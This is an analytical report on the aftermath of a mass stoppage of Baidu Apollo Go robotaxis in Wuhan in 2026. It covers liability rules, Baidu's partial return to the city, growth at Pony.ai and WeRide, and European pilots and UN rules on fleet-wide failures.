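If the police did treat the stops as violations, the fines would be small. For ordinary illegal parking, they would first order the car to leave, and could impose a fine of 50 to 200 yuan if it stayed and obstructed others. Stopping in the roadway and causing a crash or "other serious consequences" carries a fine of 200 to 500 yuan. At the maximum fine, the manufacturer would pay 50,000 yuan for 100 cars. The police can also suspend a driver's license for three months, but this penalty would have no effect on a car without a driver.

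| What happened | Who would probably answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A car blocks a lane | Manufacturer or importer, up to 500 yuan per car | Draft law |
| Another vehicle hits it | Insurer, then both sides according to fault; manufacturer or seller if a defect was the cause | Draft law and court opinion |
| A passenger is stuck for two hours | Operator | Contract with the passenger |
| Drivers lose an hour in the traffic jam | Probably nobody | No clear basis |
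| Staff arrive too late | Operator | Shanghai's measures, in Shanghai only |

Passengers have a claim because the Civil Code requires a carrier to get them to their destination within the agreed time or a reasonable one, though few would sue over a lost evening. The drivers stuck behind the cars are worse off, since the draft defines a traffic crash as an event in which a vehicle causes injury, death or property damage, which does not cover lost time. The case of a patient whose ambulance got stuck might fit the definition, but the patient would have to prove that the delay caused the harm.

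Article 101 would put more pressure on a company than all these claims combined. If the authorities suspended a fleet of 1,000 cars that each gave 20 rides a day at 14 yuan, the operator would lose 280,000 yuan in fares every day, more than five times the maximum fines for the whole outage. The authorities could also suspend only the system that failed, so companies with different systems could keep expanding, which the nationwide freeze did not allow.

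Like the safety standard, Article 101 targets manufacturers, so it would work less well against a separate operator whose engineers had caused the stoppage.

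## Baidu and its rivals after the outage

Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on April 1, 2026. Eight months later it had returned to only part of the city, and it may not have been operating commercially even there. Pony.ai and WeRide kept operating, and their fleets were much larger by autumn than in March. The national freeze on new licenses explains little of this difference because it applied to all three companies.

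### Four months without rides in Wuhan

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on April 1 that the company was taking no bookings anywhere in Wuhan. In early July, most of the cars were parked under sun covers in out-of-the-way lots, according to ifeng.

Baidu had lost Wuhan, its most important city. According to Huxiu, Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that Apollo Go was breaking even per car there, meaning that a car's fares covered the direct costs of running it, but not research or head office costs. Cheaper cars helped. Baidu put the price of its current model, the RT6, at 204,600 yuan (about $29,000), 60% less than the previous model.

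Wuhan may have provided more than half of Apollo Go's rides. FintecDaily reports a peak average of 20 rides per car per day there. At that rate, about 1,000 cars would provide 1.8 million rides in a quarter, compared with Apollo Go's total of 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2026. The estimate is rough because the cars would not have been at their peak every day and the fleet may have been larger than 1,000.

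### The partial return

Wuhan residents began posting in early August that they could call the cars again. On August 3, ifeng reported that the app accepted bookings in the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang. FintecDaily reported that users in the Economic Development Zone completed their trips, while users in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without any car accepting it.

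The reopened areas are in the west and southwest of the city. Hanyang is one of Wuhan's central districts, but the service avoided the busiest shopping areas and main roads and mostly used suburban roads with simple traffic. This was a sensible place to restart, in case the cars still tended to stop in their lanes.

Apollo Go's status since then is unclear. Around the time of Baidu's November 16 results, local officials told a resident that Apollo Go was road-testing in the Economic Development Zone to prepare for a phased return to commercial pilot operation. That is hard to reconcile with the August bookings. The August rides may have been demonstrations, or Apollo Go may have started a small commercial service and then cut it back. Neither ifeng nor FintecDaily mentions what the August riders paid, which might have shown which explanation is right.

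Huxiu reports the officials' answer and also writes that service had gradually resumed in parts of the city. By either account, most of Wuhan still had no Apollo Go service going into December 2026, and Baidu had not announced a date for resuming it in the center.

Baidu's service in Dongguan also paused in the spring, but its service in neighboring Shenzhen grew quickly over the summer.

### Baidu's public statements

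On August 18, Baidu credited Apollo Go with "an outstanding safety record" in its second-quarter results, which did not mention Wuhan (Baidu, 2026). The same day, the company updated the risk notice in Apollo Go's booking app. According to FintecDaily, the notice says that the technology is still being tested and validated, that Baidu cannot guarantee that nothing bad will happen, and that users voluntarily accept the risks by booking.

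Both statements can be true, because a service can have few injuries and still be experimental. But investors could not have learned from the results alone that the company's largest fleet was off the road for the entire quarter. The notice probably gives Baidu little protection in a serious crash, since China's Civil Code voids contract terms that exclude liability for personal injury.

On August 26, a Chinese news outlet asked Apollo Go about its return to Wuhan and what it had changed, but had received no answer by publication. The company has responded publicly to some other criticism. According to headlines on the Chinese technology site DoNews, its legal department denied claims that foreign capital controls the company and sued over a video about its shareholders. In October, Apollo Go won a British industry award for consumer service. Half a year earlier, a passenger in Wuhan had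 needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service.

### Changes in management

Chen Jingkai, the chief scientist of Baidu's driving division, who had helped create Apollo Go, announced his departure in the months after the outage. According to Huxiu, Chinese media reported that Li Yuxin, who had run a general-purpose AI agent and a consumer app at Baidu, became Apollo Go's head of product in June, but Baidu never formally announced the move.

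Neither Chen's departure nor Li's appointment is good evidence that Baidu held anyone responsible for the outage. Wang Yunpeng, who runs the division, kept the job, and no report says why Chen left. Before Li's appointment, Apollo Go reportedly had no dedicated head of product, and different teams ran the app, operations, customer service and launches in new cities. If so, perhaps nobody below Wang was responsible for the whole experience of a passenger in a stopped car, which depended on the screen, the phone line and the rescue crew working together.

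ifeng adds that the division's main goal shifted from test kilometers and permits to gross profit. Robin Li said something similar on the third-quarter earnings call, where he promised to concentrate on the cities with the strongest demand and to use the fleet more fully. This could be a lesson from Wuhan, but Baidu had fallen far behind its plans for new cities before the outage. In 2021, Li had aimed for 65 cities by 2025, and in October 2025 Apollo Go was in 22.

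### Share prices

Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 3.9% on April 29, when Bloomberg reported the freeze. Pony.ai and WeRide were both down around 2% at the time of Bloomberg's report. Hu reports falls of 2.8% for Baidu, 5.5% for Pony.ai and 4.7% for WeRide.

The two sets of figures are compatible because Baidu's 3.9% fall was an intraday low. Baidu may have recovered to close down 2.8% while its rivals kept falling. But Hu doesn't label the figures as closing prices, and those for Pony.ai and WeRide could refer to their American shares.

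Neither article gives a figure for April 1, the first trading day after the outage, or compares the falls with the wider market. If the whole market had fallen by 1% on April 29, only about 1.8 points of Baidu's fall would have been due to news about the company. The one-day falls were small compared with earlier losses. By April 29, Pony.ai's American shares had lost around 30% since the start of the year and WeRide's almost 10%.

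The small fall in Baidu's shares makes sense given how little money its robotaxis bring in. A thousand Wuhan cars, each giving 20 rides a day at 14 yuan, would have brought in about 25 million yuan ($3.6 million) in the second quarter. Baidu's revenue that quarter was 31.3 billion yuan, more than a thousand times as much. The outage could hardly have affected Baidu's current earnings, though it could still have hurt the shares by making investors less hopeful about robotaxis in the long run.

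### Rides, cities and fleets

Baidu stopped highlighting its number of rides after the outage, most likely because the number fell sharply without Wuhan. It had reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, according to China Daily, then 3.4 million and 3.2 million in the next two quarters. The release for the second quarter of 2026 doesn't include this figure, and neither does *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a DoNews article on the third quarter.

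| Measure | By the end of March 2026 | April to July | August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Go, fully driverless rides per quarter | 3.4 million, then 3.2 million | Not in the results | Not in the results |
| Apollo Go, cities worldwide | 26 | 27 | 28, then 30 |
| Pony.ai, robotaxis | About 1,450 | Over 1,700 | 2,768 |
| WeRide, robotaxis | Not available on the same basis | Over 1,800 | Over 2,300 |
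| WeRide, robotaxis in the Middle East | Not available on the same basis | About 400 | About 600 |

Rides fell slightly, from 3.4 million to 3.2 million, before the outage, which happened on the last evening of the first quarter. The Chinese New Year holiday may explain the drop.

Distance driven is a better guide to the months after the outage because Baidu still publishes it. Apollo Go's cars had driven 240 million kilometers by November 2025 and over 350 million by mid-August 2026, an average of roughly 12 million a month between those dates. In the third quarter they drove about 34 million, or just over 11 million a month. The total includes tests with a person in the car, and the early figures are rounded, so the two rates are practically the same. Apollo Go seems to have replaced much of the driving it lost in Wuhan, but it did not keep growing as it had in 2025.

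The city count is less informative because it still includes places where Apollo Go is only testing. Wuhan presumably stayed in the total all year.

Baidu's best news in China came from Shenzhen, where driverless orders rose by about 170% between the second and third quarters, after Apollo Go widened its service area and added pick-up points. Huxiu points out that Baidu did not publish the number of cars, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the growth came from more rides per car. A fleet that grew from 100 cars to 270 would produce the same increase with no change in rides per car. The second quarter may also have been unusually weak, since every operator was going through safety inspections.

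### How Pony.ai and WeRide grew

Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30, according to its third-quarter filing in Hong Kong, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). That was almost twice as many as in late March. The fleet grew by about 125 cars a month from late March to late May, then by about 250 a month through the end of September. If it kept growing at the later rate, Pony.ai would just reach its year-end target of 3,500 cars.

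Pony.ai (2026) also reported growth in robotaxi revenue, to $12.1 million in the second quarter, 691% more than a year earlier. In the third quarter, robotaxi services brought in almost $18 million, about 40% of the company's $44.6 million in revenue and nearly 50% more than in the second quarter. Annual growth slowed to 165% because the third quarter of 2025 had been much stronger than the second.

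Part of Pony.ai's growth comes from selling cars to partners, who run them with its software. In the first nine months of 2026, product revenue grew by 124.5% and service revenue by 66%, according to Huxiu. Partners will buy more cars only if the ones they have attract enough riders. Pony.ai still had an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter, more than its revenue.

Insurers do not seem to have become more worried about Pony.ai after Wuhan. The company's premium per car for the newest generation fell by 19% at renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver. The discount is decent evidence that the cars cause few costly crashes, but it is little evidence about the risk of mass outages, because insurers pay for damaged vehicles and injured people, not for a blocked ring road.

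WeRide's robotaxi revenue grew mostly outside China. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) puts that revenue at over 100 million yuan (about $14 million) for the third quarter, three times as much as a year earlier, with more than 90% from abroad. Between the end of July and the end of October, WeRide added about 200 robotaxis in the Middle East but about 300 elsewhere, probably most of them in China.

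WeRide's robotaxis in China earn surprisingly little. The company says each one gives 21 rides a day on average. At 14 yuan a ride, a car would take in about 27,000 yuan a quarter, so only about 370 cars would be needed to earn the roughly 10 million yuan that WeRide made from them. It had around 1,000 in the country in April, which suggests that fleet size is a poor measure of ridership. Many of the others may have been waiting for permits, running tests or driving for partners who keep the fares.

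### The Gulf and Hong Kong

Chinese operators were already expanding in the Gulf before the Wuhan outage. Apollo Go started a commercial driverless service in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. That month it also received Dubai's first permit for fully driverless tests and planned a fleet of more than 1,000 cars there. By mid-August it was carrying paying passengers in Dubai without a driver, with rides also available through the Uber app. It doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter, though Baidu did not give the starting number.

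The outage may have made foreign markets more attractive to Baidu, and the freeze gave all the companies a reason to send new cars abroad. But the timing suggests that both events sped up an expansion that was already happening. The companies had enough financial reason to expand abroad anyway. In WeRide's foreign markets, local partners pay for the cars and run the fleet, while WeRide supplies the technology and remote support. WeRide says its foreign business also has higher margins.

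Hong Kong's trials are much smaller. By June, the city had issued seven pilot licenses covering 63 automated vehicles across all companies, according to *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests as Baidu expands trials* (Lam, 2026). On July 13, Baidu showed reporters a seven-minute driverless route, after which an operator had to take over because the car had left its approved zone. A transport official said that day that the government would consider fully remote operation once the tests near the airport were going well enough. Five weeks later, Baidu announced that it had the city's first permits for fully driverless tests.

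Hong Kong and Dubai both let Apollo Go remove the safety operators from its cars within five months of the outage, while most of Wuhan stayed closed to it. Either Baidu told their regulators more about the cause than it has told the public, or the regulators judged that a small fleet on limited roads could not do much harm. That judgment would be reasonable for 63 cars on and around an airport island in Hong Kong, but less so for a fleet of a thousand in Dubai.

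### Protection for incumbents or lost time

The freeze may have protected established companies, because operators with permits could keep their passengers and improve their service while newcomers could not start. Pony.ai got a license for central Guangzhou in April, around the time the freeze started, and used it to build a connected service area of more than 1,000 square kilometers. A competitor that applied a month later would have had to wait.

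But the largest established company did worst in 2026, and newcomers lost little ground. XPENG had begun regular road tests in January. It finished its first production robotaxi on May 18, during the freeze, and its chairman, He Xiaopeng, took the first ride in an internal trial on July 9, according to Sina. XPENG had its Guangzhou permit by October. Momenta got permission to test in Shenzhen as soon as the freeze began to lift. Both companies could use the wait to develop their cars.

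Investors don't seem to have expected the freeze to protect Pony.ai and WeRide much either. Shares in both companies fell on April 29. If the freeze had been good for them, their shares should have risen, or at least held up better than the market. By Hu's figures, they fell further than Baidu's, but that comparison proves little because most of Baidu's business has nothing to do with robotaxis.

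Better evidence supports the view that the freeze delayed the whole industry. Huxiu cites a Caixin report that several companies expanded more slowly after regulators ordered the self-inspections. The delay was modest for the companies whose figures are public. Pony.ai raised its fleet target during the freeze, and WeRide reached the point in Guangzhou where a car's income covers its direct costs.

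A delay is more serious for a company that is running down its cash. WeRide's cash and short-term investments fell by about 2.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, to 4.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026). At that rate the money would last about 17 months, and a three-month delay would use up more than a sixth of it. WeRide's finance chief says the company has enough for more than four years, which could be right if much of the decline came from one-off investments. The company's American shares fell by about 24% over the three trading days to November 20, the day it published its results.

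The suspension in Wuhan has hurt Baidu far more than the freeze. It has lasted more than twice as long and stopped service in a city where Apollo Go had already covered its direct costs. Pony.ai has quite possibly overtaken Apollo Go as China's largest robotaxi operator by number of cars, although Baidu does not publish its fleet size. Pony.ai and WeRide would probably have gained on Apollo Go even without a national freeze, because they could keep operating in their best cities while Baidu could not.

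## European and Polish robotaxi plans after Wuhan

Baidu was preparing launches in Britain and Switzerland with local partners when its cars stopped in Wuhan, according to Courthouse News. Hands-free tests still began in eastern Switzerland on June 1, 2026, and road tests began in London on July 28, with a safety driver in each car. The partners want to remove the drivers in 2027.

| | London | Eastern Switzerland |
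|---|---|---|
| Partners | Lyft's Freenow, and Uber | PostBus |
| Permission | None needed for tests with a driver; driverless rides need approval | Special federal permit for driverless operation, June 2026 |
| Safety driver | Yes | Yes |
| Plan before the outage | Pilot in the first half of 2026 | First driverless trips in 2026, regular service in early 2027 |
| Plan since the outage | Public rides in 2027 | Regular driverless service in 2027 |

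### London and Germany

The London tests take place in Brent, a borough with both urban and suburban roads. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reports that the tests use Baidu's RT6 cars and that Baidu considers them the first road tests of a Chinese automated vehicle in the city. Freenow is a European taxi app owned by the American ride-hailing company Lyft.

Britain does not require a special permit to test a self-driving car if a driver can take over and the car is insured and roadworthy. The rules differ for carrying the public without a driver. EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) reported in late October that the companies' 2027 target depended on regulatory approval and that the service had no confirmed launch date.

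Lyft will oversee bookings and daily operations, while Baidu supplies the cars and technical support. If the cars lost contact with Baidu's platform, Baidu's engineers would have to restore the connection while Lyft's staff went out to the passengers. In Wuhan, Apollo Go handled both, and the rescue still took hours. The two companies should therefore agree in advance who decides to suspend the service.

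The London schedule has slipped only slightly. Uber said in December 2025 that it expected its pilot with Baidu to start in the first half of 2026, and the tests began four weeks after that period ended. Dent (2026), in *Lyft and Baidu start testing robotaxis in London*, describes the start as Baidu keeping a promise it made the year before. The four-week delay could have many causes. Baidu had a commercial reason to hurry, because Waymo and the British company Wayve were speeding up their own plans, according to Salisbury (2026), in *Baidu and Lyft begin London robotaxi testing*.

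Germany was the other country Lyft and Baidu named when they announced their partnership in August 2025, and they hoped to start there in 2026 too. The July 2026 announcement, as TechNode reports it, gives a date only for London.

German law already has an unusually direct rule on lost connections. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless cars in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", who may be far away. If the radio link to the supervisor breaks, Section 1e requires the car to put itself in a minimal risk condition, which Section 1d describes as stopped in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.

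Under this rule, the Wuhan cars would probably still have stopped, but in different places. The rule may even make mass stops more likely, because if a hundred cars lost their supervisors at once, they would all have to end their trips. A better rule might let a car with working sensors finish a short trip on slow streets, and require it to leave fast roads before stopping.

### Eastern Switzerland

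PostBus, the bus company of the Swiss postal service, is testing Apollo Go cars under the name AmiGo. The test area covers 80 square kilometers of countryside with poor public transport. On June 12, ten weeks after the Wuhan outage, PostBus announced that the Federal Roads Office had granted a special permit for driverless operation, according to La Télé's *CarPostal autorisée à lancer des taxis autonomes en Suisse orientale* (2026). Operators in a control center will watch the cars and step in when necessary.

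For now, safety drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must stay in the car, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post’s self-driving taxis to carry passengers from 2027*. The roads office, ASTRA, says the cars will eventually hold up to four passengers. Südostschweiz's *Automomes Fahren* (2026) gives a maximum of three during the tests, probably because the safety driver takes up a seat.

The roads office granted the permit without requiring a public explanation of why the Wuhan cars had stopped. In PostAuto's announcement, the office's director, Jürg Röthlisberger, said the permit came with "clear requirements" and "regulated responsibilities". According to the same announcement, Baidu has experience from 22 million public journeys and more than 330 million automated kilometers. Those figures are little evidence of how the cars handle the loss of the whole platform, though the roads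 office may have asked Baidu about that privately.

The AmiGo timetable may have slipped a little. Before the outage, PostAuto planned to run the first trips without safety drivers in 2026, provided the cars met all safety and quality requirements, and to start regular service in the first quarter of 2027. By June, Swissinfo gave the start of regular service only as 2027. At least one car still had a safety driver at the wheel on November 10. None of this shows that the Wuhan outage caused a delay, since trials of new technology often run late.

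PostBus plans to run only 25 cars, which would limit the damage from an outage. If all of them stopped at once, five crews that each needed half an hour per car would clear them in two and a half hours. Stopped cars could still be dangerous on Swiss country roads, where the usual speed limit is 80 km/h. At that speed, a driver who reacts within a second needs almost 60 meters to stop on a dry road and about 85 on a wet one. A robotaxi that stops just past a bend may not give the driver behind it that much room.

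The first known injury in the AmiGo tests occurred on November 10, when a reversing car touched a moving AmiGo car, according to The Machine Record's *A reversing vehicle touched an AmiGo test vehicle*. A safety driver was steering the AmiGo car manually, so the collision does not reveal much about the software. The entry is based on a list of incidents that the roads office released on November 30 under Switzerland's freedom of information law. The list does not specify who was hurt or how badly.

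Another Swiss pilot, Iamo, opened to passengers first. People in the Furttal, a valley near Zurich, have been able to book its self-driving cars since September 28, as Frank announced shortly before in *Hier kannst du ab Montag selbstfahrende Autos nutzen* (2026). The canton calls Iamo the first Swiss robotaxi service open to the public, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s first robotaxi takes to the road* (2026). WeRide supplies the driving technology, so the Wuhan outage did not stop Swiss authorities from opening a service with Chinese software to the public.

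The Furttal pilot and the commercial launch in Zagreb, the Croatian capital, could go ahead with national and local permissions, without waiting for the new United Nations regulation on automated driving, which is not yet in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has also set European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicle types since 2022.

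### Poland

Poland introduced rules for testing automated cars in 2018, when it amended its Road Traffic Law. A company needs a permit to test on public roads, and a person who can take control at any time must sit in the driver's seat. Owners of property along the planned route may object to a test. The rules are for research and do not allow a taxi service with an empty driver's seat.

The Ministry of Infrastructure was working on broader rules in 2025. Unless parliament has since replaced the 2018 conditions, Apollo Go could run tests in Warsaw like those in Brent, but not offer the driverless rides it plans for London.

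The person in the driver's seat would be a strong safeguard against an outage like the one in Wuhan. If the platform failed, each driver could take the wheel and pull off the road within a minute or two, without waiting for a crew to get through a traffic jam. If Poland allowed driverless operation, this safeguard would disappear, and lawmakers would need to decide what replaces it.

Freenow already operates in Polish cities, so it is an obvious partner for a future robotaxi service there. Baidu and Lyft intend to bring Apollo Go to several European cities, according to Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London*, but this general plan does not include a city or date for a launch in Poland.

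Four months after the outage, the Polish technology site Geekweek described the London tests as an important step toward a revolution in transport in *Lyft i Baidu rozpoczęły testy robotaxi w Londynie. To rewolucja w Europie* (2026). This is one outlet's view of the London tests and doesn't show how Polish officials or experts judge the Wuhan outage.

### Safety objections and objections to Chinese technology

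Even before the Wuhan outage, Europeans had a reason to worry about Chinese vehicles being stopped remotely. In autumn 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, reported that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could access some of its buses over the mobile network for software updates and diagnostics. In theory, Yutong could have used this access to stop the buses, though Ruter had not found an actual outage.

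That objection is about who controls the vehicle. A related one is about who can see its camera footage, which PostAuto addressed before the outage by promising to handle AmiGo's data under Swiss law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The Wuhan outage raised the separate question of whether a car can get its passengers out of traffic when a shared system fails. Waymo's cars also blocked streets in San Francisco, and Chinese technology was not at fault there.

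Privacy and outages also need different remedies. Storing the footage on European servers would protect passengers' privacy, but cars without a good fallback would still stop if those servers failed. Outages would be less dangerous if a car could drive itself to a safe place without a connection, though it could still send footage abroad when connected.

Both concerns apply to commands sent to the whole fleet. If the unconfirmed story about Baidu's engineers is true, a mistaken command stopped the Wuhan cars, and a hostile command could do the same. Having the European partner approve such commands would help against both.

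### British rules

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the basis for driverless services in Britain. In June 2025, the government planned to allow pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027. To qualify as self-driving, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. The government must set safety principles aimed at ensuring that such cars drive at least as safely as careful and competent humans.

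The act covers lost connections and safe stopping only through these general tests. A car that routinely stopped in a fast lane after losing its connection would have trouble passing them, because it would endanger other people and might commit a traffic offense. Regulations and permit conditions can be more precise, for example by setting how far a car must be able to drive without a connection to its platform.

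The act goes further on remote staff, requiring a licensed operator for any journey without a responsible person in the car. The company that runs the service is generally responsible, as the operator, for detecting and responding to problems, so regulators can ask how many people it would send if a hundred cars stopped. China's draft traffic law places no comparable duty on operators.

Companies can also apply for a permit for an automated passenger service. Before granting one, the permitting authorities must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis, must also consent to any taxi-like service there, a power San Francisco did not have over Waymo.

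Government inspectors can investigate the cause of an incident without having to assign blame. They are better placed to find a shared cause behind several collisions than police who examine one collision at a time.

British rules could address a fleet-wide stop because they cover the operator as well as the car, but this depends on the details of the licenses and permits. Requiring only a phone line and a general emergency plan might not have helped Zhou or Lu. A permit could also require the operator to disconnect part of its fleet in a supervised exercise, which would test the weakness directly.

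### What UN Regulation No. 185 requires

UN Regulation No. 185 sets common rules for approving vehicle types with automated driving systems. A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the text on June 24, 2026. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave an expected date about a month after adoption, which was too early.

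A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to the UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the new framework should keep countries from taking separate approaches.

The regulation relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on tests with fixed pass marks, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a documented safety argument, which the Chinese standard calls a safety file. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which reviews the draft parallel text, quotes the requirement that the system's driving behavior "shall not cause a collision". This requirement leaves room for dispute, because a manufacturer whose car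 stopped in a fast lane could argue that the driver who hit it caused the collision.

The first version leaves remote assistance and connectivity for later work, according to *ADS*, one of the GlobalAutoRegs website's summaries of the drafters' working papers. General duties still apply, including those for a car that leaves its operating limits because it has lost its connection. In October, Britain suggested developing requirements for what a car does when expected remote support is missing (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The June draft of China's standard already had such a rule.

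**Safe stopping.** The regulation calls the minimal risk condition a "mitigated risk condition". It sets out when a car must reach this state, but not how or where. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives four examples of where a car could end up: in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway after taking an exit, or in the nearest parking spot. The Wuhan cars stopped in their lanes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, other guidance concerns a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic. An authority could use that paragraph against cars that stop in their lanes when they could stop somewhere better.

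The text mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Remote termination disables automated driving until somebody lifts the order. The drafters at first disagreed about what "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" meant. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to treat both as support for a car that keeps doing all the driving. These papers set no number of remote staff per car and no deadline for reaching a stopped car.

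**Incident reports.** A manufacturer must report when a car needs to reach a mitigated risk condition and fails. But it need not report a car that reaches this condition in an unsafe place, as the engineering standards body SAE pointed out in *ADS* (April 2026). On this reading, the cars that stood still in Wuhan, at least a hundred of them, all reached the condition, so the stops alone might not have required any reports under this rule. Serious collisions would have to be reported, but the rear-end collisions in Wuhan may have been too minor to count, because the reporting rules use the sudden change in a vehicle's speed as one measure of severity.

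Late answers from remote staff might also go unreported. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarizes a proposal to stop counting departures from the planned remote support as failures that manufacturers must report, on the grounds that the regulation's performance section contains no such requirement. That reading may be correct, but the change would hide an early sign of trouble like the growing queue at Waymo.

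Britain's October papers identify two more gaps in the rules that matter for a mass stop. The rules do not explain how the thresholds for single occurrences relate to the categories for systemic problems. They also do not require the car to record a remote termination, so if an operator wrongly ordered a hundred cars to stop, the required records might not show the order.

### Whether the UN rules would catch a fleet-wide stop

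As written, the UN regulation is much better at catching faults in one vehicle type than failures of the service behind a fleet. An approval authority could still catch such a failure in advance by asking for evidence of what happens when every car loses access to the platform at once. After Wuhan this is an obvious hazard, and a safety case that ignored it would be weak. But the regulation does not seem to require this test, so a less thorough authority might not ask for it.

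In a paper of October 2, the European Commission suggested requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures and separating the duties of operators from those of manufacturers. Separating those duties would suit London, where Lyft will run a service with Baidu's cars.

This proposal is the closest thing to a European regulatory response to Wuhan, and the outage quite possibly influenced it. But the published summary gives no reason for the proposal, and the San Francisco stoppage could have prompted it on its own. The permits and test dates in Switzerland and Britain provide no clear evidence that Wuhan changed any decision.

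Any new UN requirement will take time. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that in November the European Union, Britain, China, the United States and three other countries asked for a mandate to prepare amendments. The plan calls for a first set of drafts by January 2028 and the last by January 2029. The accompanying guidance may be ready sooner but is not binding. If Apollo Go keeps to its timetable, it will be carrying passengers in driverless cars in London and eastern Switzerland before a UN rule on fleet-wide failures exists, and national permits will have to address such failures until then.
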